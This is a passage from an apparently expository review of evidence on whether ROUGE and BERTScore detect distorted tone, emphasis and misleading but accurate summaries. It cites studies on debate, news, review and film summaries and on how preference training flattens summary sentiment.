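The best evidence for the metrics outside news comes from French political debates. For *FREDSum* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2023), raters read summaries of 50 debates and scored each from 1 to 5 for readability, informativity and faithfulness. Informativity meant how well the summary captured the essence and context of the debate, and faithfulness meant how free it was of invented facts. Pearson's coefficients were much higher than in most of the news studies:

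| Metric | Informativity | Faithfulness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

BERTScore's 0.69 correlation for informativity is encouraging, since a rater who looks for the essence of a debate will probably notice if one speaker's case is missing. However, the systems differed greatly in quality. BARThez, an older French model that had to process the debates in short pieces, averaged 1.80 for faithfulness and invented facts in 48 of its 50 summaries. OpenAssistant averaged 2.61 and ChatGPT 4.50. BERTScore ranked these three systems in the same order, and a gap that wide could produce a correlation of 0.64 even if the metric could not distinguish one ChatGPT summary from another. Rennard and colleagues do not report correlations within each system, which would show whether it can. Their results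 do show that both metrics can help separate a system that mostly fails from one that mostly works.

### Raters who saw the reference and raters who saw the source

The correlation also depends on what the raters were shown. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* compared four ways of rating the same set of summaries, which 12 systems produced from 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. In the first, raters saw only the summary and judged how good it seemed as a summary of some longer article. In the second, they saw the article and judged whether the summary contained "all and only the important aspects". In the third, they saw the reference and judged whether the two summaries contained similar information, regardless of wording. In the fourth, annotators counted how many of the reference's facts appeared in the summary, and the researchers adjusted the count to penalise length.

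The table gives Kendall's coefficient at the system level. The last row treats summary length in words as a metric.

| Metric | Summary only | With article | With reference | Facts from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | −0.09 | −0.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Length | 0.58 | 0.73 | −0.47 | −0.18 |

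ROUGE-1 agreed very closely with the raters who had the reference, but it ordered 40 of the 66 pairs of systems differently from the raters who had the article. The pattern was the same for individual summaries, where BERTScore's correlation was 0.40 with the raters who had the reference and 0.00 with those who had the article.

These figures are weak evidence that the metrics reward only likeness to the reference, because the raters who had the article were a poor standard. They agreed with one another at only 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their preferences followed length closely. Their average ratings of the systems correlated at 0.93 with those of the raters who never saw an article. In a smaller check on four raters, a rater's score for a summary with the article was easier to predict from the same rater's score without it (0.40) than from other raters' scores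 with it (0.19). Many of these raters were probably judging whether a summary looked informative, which does not require checking its emphasis against the source.

The high figures in the reference column are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show that ROUGE and BERTScore measure similarity to the reference, which is useful only if the reference is good. Here, raters who had the article gave the references an average of 2.94 out of 5, lower than any of the four systems in a follow-up comparison. The same raters scored GPT-3, an early large language model, highest at 3.76, although its summaries contained only 27% of the reference's facts. That was the lowest share of the four systems, and the highest was 43%.

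The metrics also correlated well with the count of reference facts on other kinds of text. On SamSum, a collection of chat conversations, the system-level correlation was 0.93 for ROUGE-1 and 0.86 for BERTScore, and ROUGE-2 ranked the eight systems exactly as the annotators did. Summary-level correlations were lower, at 0.44 for ROUGE-1 and 0.42 for BERTScore, and they fell to 0.29 and 0.28 on the one-sentence BBC summaries of XSum. These figures use the recall versions of the metrics because the fact count also measures recall. ROUGE is a reasonable tool for finding out which system covers more of a balanced reference.

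### What the raters judged

None of these studies asked raters whether a summary kept the tone of its source or gave each viewpoint its proper weight. *SummEval* and the 2019 study asked about relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. Summary B of the clinic survey, which mentions only the complaints, is accurate, grammatical and coherent, so it could lose marks only on relevance. *SummEval* defined relevance as the selection of important content and told annotators to penalise redundant and excess information. The complaints are arguably important and B repeats nothing, so a rater who followed the instructions literally might not mark it down much, though a rater who considered the 90 patients it leaves out would.

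The sentence "Some patients praised the new clinic, but others complained about long waits" makes the survey look evenly split. It is true and mentions both sides, so it would do well on all four qualities. The fact count in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, like Pyramid scores, would penalise it only if the annotator had recorded "most" as part of a fact. Raters have more room to judge balance when they score coverage in *SQuALITY* or informativity in *FREDSum*, but they could still give a high mark for including both sides without considering their proportions.

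Raters of the debate summaries had no separate score for errors of tone. Rennard and colleagues traced some of ChatGPT's invented content to attempts to convey how a speaker had sounded, such as reporting irony where there was none. Raters could record this only as a lack of faithfulness, alongside made-up facts and figures. A summary that made a speaker sound slightly harsher without inventing anything would probably still have received full marks.

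The correlations therefore cannot show whether the metrics detect distorted emphasis. The noun-phrase version of ROUGE showed that a metric can match ratings without measuring who did what. If raters gave the even-split sentence and a balanced summary the same marks, a metric that agreed with them perfectly would also score the two equally.

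## Can the metrics pick out summaries that are accurate but misleading?

Checking whether the metrics give lower scores to summaries that people have marked as misleading is a more direct test than using general quality ratings. *Extractive is not Faithful*, by Zhang and colleagues (not the developers of BERTScore), includes such marks for its 1,600 summaries of news articles.

### Faults in copied text

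Sixteen programs each summarised the same 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles by copying sentences, or in a few cases clauses, in their original order. A copied sentence cannot contain a name or number that the article lacks, so any fault has to come from what the program placed next to it or left out. This makes the summaries useful for studying distortion without invented facts.

Two annotators labelled each summary independently, from a team of four researchers and students in language processing. They looked for five faults:

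| Fault | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "he" or "that" points to something different from what it meant in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect connection | A linking word or a clause joins statements that the article does not join | 1.1% |
| Incomplete connection | A linking word or a clause lacks the statement it depends on | 10.7% |
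| Other misleading information | The summary leaves a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

The two "incorrect" faults make a summary false. One article says that an Indian army team plans to climb Mount Everest to collect the thousands of pounds of litter that climbers leave there. A summary left out the litter, so "That's why" seemed to refer to the previous sentence, which said that most climbers fail to reach the top. Another summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", which implies that they died collecting it. The article supports the statements in the other three groups, at least on a literal reading.

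### The "misleading" label

The summary about the steak contest belongs to the last group. According to the article, Molly Schuyler, a 124-pound mother of four, beat teams of football players and professional wrestlers by eating more than 13 pounds of steak in 20 minutes. The summary consists of three sentences from the article, which introduce the players and wrestlers, report that the contest "wasn't even close", and give the 13 pounds. It never mentions Schuyler, so a reader will probably credit the men with winning. The error comes entirely from which sentences were selected, as in summary B of the clinic survey.

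Annotators could use this label only for a problem that fitted none of the other four, so the 4.9% leaves out some misleading summaries that received a different label. For example, one article says that early news reports called the Busby sisters in Texas the first all-female quintuplets born in the US, then explains that a Texas family had quintuplet girls in 1959. A summary kept only the words "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets", which the study classes as an incomplete connection. The boundary between the labels is also blurred in the steak summary, which opens with "On one side", a phrase on the study's list of linking words, and never gives the other side.

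The "misleading" label is more subjective than the others. The annotators resolved their disagreements about references and connections by discussion, but they could still disagree about whether a summary was misleading. The study counts a summary as misleading only if both annotators flagged it, even for different reasons, which leaves 79 of the 149 that at least one flagged. The agreement is also somewhat inflated, because annotators rechecked any summary that only their partner had flagged and could see the partner's answer when they did.

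### How the scores compared with the label

Zhang and colleagues tested ROUGE-2, BERTScore and three metrics designed to detect false statements. FactCC checks whether the source supports each sentence of the summary, and DAE checks whether it supports each grammatical link between words. QuestEval draws questions from both the summary and the source, then compares the answers found in each.

They also built their own detector, ExtEval, which adds up four measures. Three check for broken references and connections. The fourth, SentiBias, measures tone. A language model scores the sentiment of every sentence, and SentiBias is the difference between the summary's average score and the article's.

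The table gives the Pearson correlation between each measure and the annotators' labels across all 1,600 summaries. A positive figure means the measure tended to give faulty summaries worse scores. The last column uses the number of different faults in each summary, from 0 to 5.

| Measure | Misleading | All five faults |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.11 | 0.37 |
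| FactCC | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| SentiBias | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ExtEval (all four measures) | 0.04 | 0.54 |

ROUGE-2 barely responded to misleading summaries. The checks for false statements did little better, because FactCC examines one sentence at a time and DAE one link between words, so a sentence copied from the source passes. ExtEval was the best at detecting faults overall but nearly useless for detecting misleading summaries. A metric can therefore do well across all five types of fault and still miss misleading summaries, which account for only 79 of the 578 faults recorded.

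Developers normally use BERTScore to compare a summary with a reference summary, but an appendix explains that here it compared each summary with the source article. The 0.11 and 0.37 therefore don't show how the usual BERTScore would do. Of the measures in the table, only ROUGE-2 used a reference.

Every word of these summaries came from the article, but the 16 programs' average precision was only 0.89 to 0.95, because removing a word's neighbours changes its embedding. This probably explains why BERTScore did better on broken context, with a correlation of 0.29 for incomplete connections and 0.21 for incomplete references. The steak summary keeps its three sentences whole, so most of its words would still match themselves closely. Precision against the source also cannot detect an omission. Summary B would score well because the survey does contain the complaints, however many patients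 were happy.

### How high could the correlation have gone?

A correlation of 0.11 looks negligible, but rarity limits how high these figures can go. When one of the two variables is a yes-or-no label, Pearson's coefficient simplifies to

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) ÷ *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *M*₁ is the average score of the misleading summaries, *M*₀ is the average of the rest, *s* is the standard deviation of all the scores, and *p* is the share of summaries that are misleading. With 79 misleading summaries out of 1,600, the square root is only 0.217.

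If a metric's scores followed a bell curve, its *r* could reach only 0.47, even if it gave the 79 misleading summaries the 79 worst scores. Their average would then be about 2.18 standard deviations from that of the others, which gives an *r* of 2.18 × 0.217, or 0.47. SentiBias reached about 30% of that maximum, BERTScore 23% and ROUGE-2 6%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using such scores to send the worst-scoring summaries to a human editor. If an editor checked 79 of the 1,600 at random, about four would be misleading. If the scores of misleading summaries and of the rest follow bell curves with the same spread, the 79 worst by ROUGE-2 would include about five misleading ones, compared with about nine for BERTScore and 12 for SentiBias. BERTScore and SentiBias therefore help somewhat, but an editor who relied on either would miss most of the misleading summaries.

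Rarity alone cannot explain the low figures. Only 18 summaries had an incorrect connection, which limits the highest possible figure to about 0.28, yet FactCC reached 0.24 on that fault and BERTScore 0.18. Many of those 18 came from a single program that stitched clauses together, so the metrics' scores may reflect its choppy style.

Disagreement between the annotators also lowers the highest score a metric could reach, but not to the level of these scores. If both annotators flagged summaries equally often, the counts of 149 and 79 give a correlation of about 0.67 between their labels.

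The sampling error is about ±0.05, and probably more, because all the programs summarised the same 100 articles. ROUGE-2's 0.03 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the gap between BERTScore and SentiBias could easily be due to chance.

### What the sentiment measure can and cannot find

SentiBias comes closest to measuring emphasis, but its result of 0.14 depended heavily on the software that scored the sentiment. In a comparison on 15 of the 16 programs, the study's chosen tool reached 0.15, while two alternatives reached 0.06 and 0.05. Choosing the best of three tools on the same summaries probably makes the result look a little better than it would on new ones.

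The method also ignores words such as "most" and "a few" unless they change a sentence's sentiment. Suppose the clinic survey had 100 one-sentence comments, and that a positive sentence scores 1 and a negative one 0. The source would average 0.9. Summary B, which reports only the complaints, would score 0, a gap of 0.9, so SentiBias would rightly flag it. Summary C, which reports only the praise, would have a gap of 0.1. But a balanced summary in two sentences, "Most patients praised the clinic. A few complained about waits", would average 0.5 and have a gap of 0.4, so SentiBias would rate it worse than C.

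The steak summary shows another gap in the method. Crediting the wrong people with a victory need not change the tone at all.

### The extracts with the highest ROUGE scores

Two of the 16 programs were "oracles", which could see the reference and picked the text from the article that gave the highest ROUGE score against it. One picked whole sentences and the other picked clauses. They show what happens when a program maximises ROUGE by copying. The table compares them with three other programs by the average number of different faults per summary.

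| Program | ROUGE-2 | Faults per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, clauses | 33.4 | 1.04 |
| Oracle, sentences | 25.1 | 0.63 |
| MatchSumm (best of the rest on ROUGE-2) | 15.4 | 0.22 |
| First three sentences of the article | 13.0 | 0.05 |
| TextRank with sentence embeddings (lowest ROUGE-2) | 8.9 | 0.58 |

The oracles came first and second on ROUGE-2 and had the most faults. The program with the fewest faults, which copied the article's first three sentences, came tenth. Zhang and colleagues explain that the opening of a news article usually makes sense on its own, whereas the sentence oracle often took sentences from the middle, where words like "he" and "but" depend on earlier sentences. The clause oracle ran fragments together and produced the summary in which climbers died "to clean up the trash". ROUGE cannot detect these faults because it counts matching words and word pairs wherever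 they came from.

Across all 16 programs, the correlation between ROUGE-2 and the number of faults was 0.71, so higher scores went with more faults. The two oracles alone account for this. Without them, the published averages for the other 14 programs give a correlation of about −0.75, meaning that programs with higher ROUGE scores had fewer faults. This is evidence in ROUGE's favour for ordinary use, where a program cannot see the reference, but the oracles are a reason to be cautious about treating the score as a target.

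We can't learn much about emphasis from either pattern, because most of the faults are broken references and connections. For misleading summaries alone, the correlation with ROUGE-2 across the 16 programs was −0.01. Copying the opening would also summarise a set of customer reviews poorly, because the first three sentences might all come from one unhappy customer.

### Summaries in a model's own words

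Current language models mostly write their own sentences, so results from tests on copied text may not apply to them. Later studies have tested the metrics on summaries that reword the source, though none labeled which summaries were accurate but misleading.

The most favourable result for the metrics comes from *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025). The researchers built 370 summaries of political opinion articles so that they knew in advance how much each one covered. Annotators highlighted the passages that argued for one political side, a language model reworded each passage as a key point, and the researchers combined different selections of points. They added points from the opposing side, or points with their meaning reversed, to some summaries.

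In one example, the source contains three criticisms of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. A poor summary includes two of them, but it also praises the election police proposal that the source criticizes and adds a point from the other side. Its coverage is 2 out of 3, and 2 of its 4 points are faithful to the source.

Coverage had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with the recall version of ROUGE-L and 0.53 with that of BERTScore. A language model that read the source and graded coverage reached 0.71. But in choosing which of two summaries of the same source had better coverage, BERTScore was right 82% of the time, ROUGE-L 78% and the language model 74%. Both metrics can therefore detect missing points, even after rewording.

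The metrics probably did better on this test because summaries with more points are usually longer, and so have more words to match, and because many of the summaries differed widely in quality. The test also counts points without weighing them, so a summary that listed every argument but gave one most of the space would get full marks for coverage. Ri and colleagues describe their measures as reference-free, so ROUGE and BERTScore apparently compared the summaries with the source here too.

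The metrics did much worse on reviews. For Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, three raters scored 13 summaries of customer reviews for each of 32 products. Two of their seven criteria come close to emphasis. Aspect coverage asks whether the summary includes the main things that reviewers discussed, and sentiment consistency asks whether it reflects the reviewers' consensus on each. These are Spearman's coefficients at the summary level:

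| Metric | Aspect coverage | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.51 | −0.45 |
| BERTScore | −0.51 | −0.41 |

The metrics tended to prefer the summaries that raters thought worse, probably because people had written the references in the first person, in the style of a review. Summaries from three older programs that learned from reviews would resemble the references more than those from nine language models, but the raters scored those three programs lowest on both criteria. The reference was also one of the 13 rated summaries. It would match itself perfectly, yet on average the raters put it below all nine language models on both criteria. The correlations were negative for all seven criteria, including fluency, which suggests that writing style outweighed everything else. The result is strong evidence against using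 these references to grade language models, but it does not show how the metrics respond to tone alone.

Other studies report less negative results. *OpinSummEval* (2023), which also used ratings of sentiment consistency in summaries of opinions, found ROUGE unsatisfactory but reported strong correlations for metrics based on neural networks. The recall version of BERTScore was the best of the variants. Recall does not penalise extra material, which may help it with longer summaries. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), four people rated the coverage of 126 summaries of arguments. A score that used BERTScore to match arguments correlated with their ratings at 0.25 across topics, and at best 0.40. A language model acting as judge reached 0.77 and 0.80.

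Pastorino and Moosavi's framing labels would allow a more direct test. Their 15,499 summaries are mostly in the models' own words, and framing is common enough in them that its frequency would limit the correlation much less. If half the summaries were framed, a normally distributed score that separated them perfectly from the rest would have a correlation of about 0.80 with the labels. But they do not report how ROUGE or BERTScore scored the framed summaries, so their argument that standard metrics largely miss framing rests on examples and on what the metrics were designed to measure.

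## Do higher scores go with keeping the tone of the source?

Labelling framing takes expert judgement, but software can score the sentiment of any text, so several studies report a measure of tone alongside ROUGE or BERTScore for the same summaries. The two can diverge widely, as an example from *OpinSummEval* shows. The human-written reference summary of a family-run restaurant's reviews said that it was going downhill, that the gyro meat didn't seem fresh and that customers should avoid the gyros. The language model T5 wrote "I love pita cafe. The food is delicious and the service is great", and said the gyro meat is fresh. Its summary scored 34.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, above T5's average of 27.1. ROUGE counts "fresh" as a match, although the two summaries disagree about the meat.

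### Verdicts on films

One summary cannot show whether this is typical. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested 15 programs on film reviews, where the right tone is known. The staff of the website Rotten Tomatoes write a verdict summing up the critics' reviews of each film, and the site publishes the percentage of those reviews that its staff counted as positive. The collection covers 9,095 films, with about 27 short reviews for each and an average verdict length of 32 tokens.

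The researchers trained a version of BERT to score the sentiment of passages about films, then compared each program's summaries with the percentages. They report R², the share of the differences between films that the sentiment of the summaries accounts for. The staff's verdicts reached only 0.70, partly because the sentiment model makes mistakes. The table shows seven of the programs, with ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

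| Program | R² with share of positive reviews | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.166 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.262 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.254 |
| QT (copies sentences from reviews) | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| T5-Small | 0.441 | 0.234 |
| REFLECT (reinforcement learning version) | 0.225 | 0.218 |
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.176 |

GPT-4 kept the tone best, but only two programs scored lower on ROUGE-1. AceSum, which kept it worst, scored higher than GPT-4.

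Length explains much of GPT-4's low score. Its summaries averaged 133 tokens, and the staff's verdicts averaged 31. If ROUGE-1 here means F1, as is standard, a 133-token summary could score at most 2 × 31 ÷ (133 + 31), or 0.38, even if it contained every word of the verdict. GPT-4's 0.166 corresponds to about 14 matching words. Flan-T5-XL had the best score, 0.262, which corresponds to about eight matching words if its summaries were as long as the verdicts. GPT-4 therefore probably included more of the staff's words than Flan-T5-XL did. A longer summary also gives the sentiment model more text to judge, and DeYoung and colleagues suspect that this helped GPT-4. Their prompt asked GPT-4 for "an opinionated summary" in its own words, which would make the tone clearer and the wording less like the staff's.

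The results for the other programs favour ROUGE. Across all 15, the published figures for R² and ROUGE-1 have a Spearman correlation of 0.40, which rises to 0.88 without GPT-4 and QT. Most of the remaining 13 learned from the staff's verdicts, and the ones that learned best got closer to both the wording and the tone. ROUGE-1 was a good guide to tone among programs that wrote in a similar style, but failed badly for the one that didn't.

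### Products, politics and Yelp reviews

Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, measured the difference in tone between source and summary much as SentiBias does. They scored each sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and took the gap between the source's average and the summary's. They did this for 12 programs that summarised Amazon reviews of 200 products. In their published figures, programs with higher ROUGE-1 scores tended to have smaller gaps (Spearman correlation of 0.57).

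They also tested eight programs on groups of political news articles, using a score that runs from liberal to conservative. Here the correlation was 0.76, but GPT-4 was again an exception, with the third-highest ROUGE-1 (42.4 out of 100) and the third-largest gap from the articles' political balance. LexRank, a 2004 program that copies sentences, had a lower ROUGE-1 of 38.7 but stayed closer to that balance.

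*OpinSummEval* found no such link between the metrics and people's judgments of tone. Two annotators rated summaries that 14 programs wrote from Yelp reviews of 100 businesses and products. For sentiment consistency, they judged whether a summary captured the reviewers' main feeling about each aspect, such as the food or the service. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The table gives Kendall's coefficient between the metrics and these ratings.

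| Metric | Whole programs | Individual summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| BARTScore, reading the reviews | 0.77 | 0.34 |

Recall was the best of BERTScore's three versions, which *OpinSummEval* attributes to the fact that recall checks whether the reference's important opinions appear in the summary. But its coefficient was only 0.13, which means that it put about 51 of the 91 pairs of programs in the same order as the annotators, while guessing would get about 45. BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model is to write the summary after reading the reviews, did far better without using a reference. Because of *OpinSummEval*'s results, *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) left ROUGE and BERTScore out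 of its evaluation.

ROUGE-1's coefficient is negative because the programs that scored highest on it, COOP, PlanSum and RecurSum, came eighth, ninth and thirteenth for sentiment consistency. They scored between 33 and 35 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while GPT-3.5, which came first for sentiment consistency, scored 26.6. *OpinSummEval* copied most of the specialised programs' scores from earlier papers, so differences in ROUGE settings may account for a few points of the gap.

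Differences in the references may explain why these results differ from those of Lei's group. The human summary of the restaurant reviews, like the references that Siledar's group used, is in the first person ("I was a little disappointed"). A program can imitate that style while getting the opinion wrong. The Amazon references came from professional review sites and list a product's good and bad points separately, so a program that learns to imitate them also learns to mention both.

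### Improving the tone and checking the score

Summarization programs differ in many ways besides tone, so comparing them cannot show whether tone itself affects ROUGE scores. A better test is to bring the tone of one program's summaries closer to the source's and check whether the scores rise.

DeYoung and colleagues had each program write five drafts. One model estimated the share of positive reviews from the reviews, another scored the sentiment of each draft, and the researchers kept the draft whose score was closest to the estimate. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 0.37 and the drafts scored from 0.24 to 0.43. The chosen draft, at 0.406, was identical to one that scored 0.434 except for a stray "The script" at the end. Two meaningless words decided the choice, so the selection is partly noise.

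Even so, the method worked well on average, raising R² for all 13 programs the researchers tried. PRIMERA's rose from 0.608 to 0.749, above the staff's 0.697. Two of the researchers also compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries without knowing which was which, and they significantly preferred the sentiment of the selected ones. The pairs came from the fifth with the largest differences in sentiment, so the improvement would be harder to notice in a typical pair.

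ROUGE-1 fell for 11 of the 13 programs, and PRIMERA's went from 0.254 to 0.240. The drop probably came from how the drafts were generated rather than from the better tone. The researchers had used a method that forces drafts to differ from one another, which pushes some of them away from the program's most likely wording. When they repeated the test with ordinary drafts, PRIMERA's R² still rose, to 0.685, and its ROUGE-1 stayed at 0.254. Across the ten programs with separate results for ordinary drafts, R² rose by between 0.08 and 0.38 while ROUGE-1 changed by no more than 0.007 in either direction, so the improvement in tone had almost no effect on ROUGE.

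Lei and colleagues instead changed the training. They first trained Flan-T5 to imitate human-written summaries of Amazon reviews, then rewarded it for summaries with a smaller gap in tone. The table shows the gap as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Training | Gap in tone | ROUGE-1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries only | 0.215 | 29.2 |
| With a reward for matching the tone | 0.155 | 25.2 |
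| With rewards for tone and content | 0.184 | 28.1 |
| With rewards for tone, content and fluency | 0.182 | 28.4 |

Rewarding tone alone produced the smallest gap in tone and the lowest ROUGE-1. Some of that drop in ROUGE reflected a real flaw, because a reward for tone alone does not train the model to mention the right features of the product. Adding a reward for content recovered most of the lost ROUGE but lost about half of the improvement in tone. The final version had a significantly smaller gap than the starting model, and its drop in ROUGE was not significant.

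In one example, the starting model's summary of hiking boot reviews contained only praise. The final version added "Some reports of blisters after a few months of use". Lei and colleagues warn that a summary containing only the majority's opinion can still get a high ROUGE score. Summary C of the clinic survey has this fault. The human-written reference summaries had a gap of 0.179, about the same as the final version's, so they were not a perfect standard of tone either.

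### When training flattens the tone

Developers often train a summariser in two stages. It first learns to imitate human summaries. Then people choose between pairs of summaries, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the summariser learns to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, measured how the second stage changed tone. They trained two small language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, on Reddit posts and CNN/Daily Mail articles, keeping only sources with a clearly positive or negative tone. Their main measure was the variance of the sentiment scores, which falls as summaries become more alike in tone. They also varied β, a penalty for straying too far from the first-stage version of the summariser.

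| Training | Variance of sentiment | ROUGE-L (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.210 | 35.8 |
| Second stage, β = 0.05 | 0.184 | 36.2 |
| Second stage, β = 0.10 | 0.121 | 36.8 |
| Second stage, β = 0.20 | 0.073 | 37.1 |

ROUGE-L rose at every step while the variance fell by almost two thirds. The spread of sentiment in the summaries also moved further from that in the sources, so the second stage was not simply correcting exaggeration in the first. The difference between the two spreads, where 0 means identical, grew from 0.082 after the first stage to 0.145 at β = 0.10. Three people who compared 50 pairs also found the second-stage summaries more neutral. Direct preference optimisation, a different training method, flattened the tone less but also raised ROUGE-L.

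A developer who looked only at ROUGE-L would see steady progress. The rising scores don't prove that ROUGE-L gives flat summaries higher scores, because preference training may have improved the choice of content at the same time. The total gain was also only 1.3 points.

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the flattening to the penalty, which seems inconsistent with their formula. Training aims to maximise *R* − β × *KL*, where *R* is the reward and *KL* measures how far the summariser's word probabilities have moved from those of the first-stage model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes such a penalty as a way to keep the model close to that starting point. Here the starting point is the most expressive model in the table, so a stronger penalty should keep the variance closer to 0.210.

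Suppose that the first-stage model is equally likely to write a neutral summary and an expressive one, and that the reward for the neutral one is higher by 0.1. After ideal training, the neutral summary is e^(0.1 ÷ β) times as likely as the expressive one, so its probability is 88% at β = 0.05, 73% at 0.10 and 62% at 0.20. The formula predicts that a stronger penalty makes summaries less neutral, but the table shows the opposite. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) applied the same kind of penalty to a different task and found that stronger penalties did keep a model closer to its starting point.

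The evidence against the penalty is also weak. Krasitskii and colleagues estimated how much each part of the training suppressed emotional words, and they attribute about 82% of the suppression to the penalty. But their figures are 0.82 for the penalty, 0.75 for a limit on the size of training steps and 0.58 for the reward. These add up to 2.15, so they cannot be shares of one total. Each figure is probably the share of that part's own influence that was negative.

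A companion paper by the same group, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), gives the penalty's share as 62%. It also reports ROUGE-L scores of 41.9 to 42.6 for the same models, collections and penalties, about five and a half points higher than in the other paper. In both papers, ROUGE-L rises as the tone flattens, but the discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

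Their proposed remedy weakens the penalty only for emotional words. At β = 0.10, it improved the tone, raising the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, but ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 36.8 to 36.5. This supports their explanation but makes the flattening more puzzling. If the reward favours neutral words, a weaker penalty should make the summaries even flatter. If it favours emotional words, the second stage should not have flattened them.

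### A high BERTScore with the wrong sentiment

All of these tests of training used ROUGE. For BERTScore, the closest evidence comes from *NewsLensAI*, a two-page abstract by Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh (2026). They had language models summarise 1,500 news articles, with and without the article's people, places, organisations and dates listed in the prompt. They then used classifiers to compare the sentiment and political leaning of each summary with those of its article.

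| Measure | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with list | Gemini 1.5 with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.865 |
| Sentiment matches the article | 60.2% | 66.1% | 69.3% |
| Political leaning changes | 41.3% | 26.7% | 24.5% |

Adding the list improved all three measures for Llama 3, so BERTScore and tone preservation improved together. But Gemini had a lower BERTScore than Llama 3 with the list and did slightly better on both sentiment and political leaning. Even at Llama 3's best BERTScore, 0.881, about 500 of the 1,500 summaries had a different sentiment from their articles. Some of these differences may not be faults, because the prompt asked for an "unbiased" summary, and following that instruction might well mean toning down an angry article.

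It is unclear which texts Maheshwari and colleagues compared the generated summaries with when they computed BERTScore. They write that they used references, but they describe no reference summaries for their articles, and they use the score to measure factual consistency with the source. They may have compared each summary with the full article. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of summaries of life stories, did compare summaries with their sources, and it used only BERTScore precision because the metric was designed for references. F1 would penalise a summary for everything in the article that it leaves out.

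If the articles served as references, the list of names could have raised BERTScore without any change in tone. More names in the summary would give more words in the article a close match, and the share of names shared by the article and summary rose from 93.1% to 98.7%. Better evidence would come from sorting the 1,500 summaries by whether their sentiment matched and comparing the average BERTScore of the two groups, but the abstract doesn't report this.

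### When the reviews change but the film stays the same

A program can also get the tone wrong by responding too little to its source. DeYoung and colleagues tested this by shuffling the reviews of each film 100 times (ten times for GPT-4, on a smaller sample, to save money). The order of the reviews should not affect the verdict, yet the sentiment of most programs' summaries varied noticeably. GPT-4's varied less, and QT's didn't vary at all because its design ignores order. ROUGE-1 also varied between shuffles. The researchers did not check whether the summaries with the most accurate tone also had the highest ROUGE-1, which would have tested the metric directly with everything else held constant.

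They then took films with mixed reviews and deleted the positive ones in steps of 10% until none remained, and did the same with the negative ones. The summaries responded too weakly, tending to stay positive or negative until the balance of the reviews had changed a lot, and then flipping. GPT-4's R² fell from 0.808 to 0.457, which put it ninth of the 15 programs, while PRIMERA's fell only from 0.608 to 0.572. The researchers speculate that models may have memorised the original verdicts during training. This is plausible for GPT-4, because its prompt included the film's title, which it could have linked to a memorised verdict.

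A reference-based metric would be misleading in this test because nobody wrote new verdicts for the altered sets of reviews. ROUGE could only compare the summaries with the original verdicts, so a program that ignored the deletions and repeated the film's reputation would score best. The clinic survey had the same problem, since its results reversed while the reference stayed the same.

### Reviews of clinical trials

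In a medical review, the overall finding on whether a treatment works is similar to tone. DeYoung and colleagues repeated their comparison on reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of clinical trials. They used software called RobotReviewer to classify whether each summary reported a significant effect, then checked its output against the review's statistical result.

The software is a crude measure. On the summaries that Cochrane's own reviewers wrote, its answers agreed with the statistics 68.6% of the time. Always answering "no effect" would do equally well, because only about 31% of the reviews in the development set reported a significant effect. The researchers therefore also used a macro-averaged F1 score, which gives equal weight to both answers. The human summaries scored 0.58, compared with about 0.41 for always answering "no effect".

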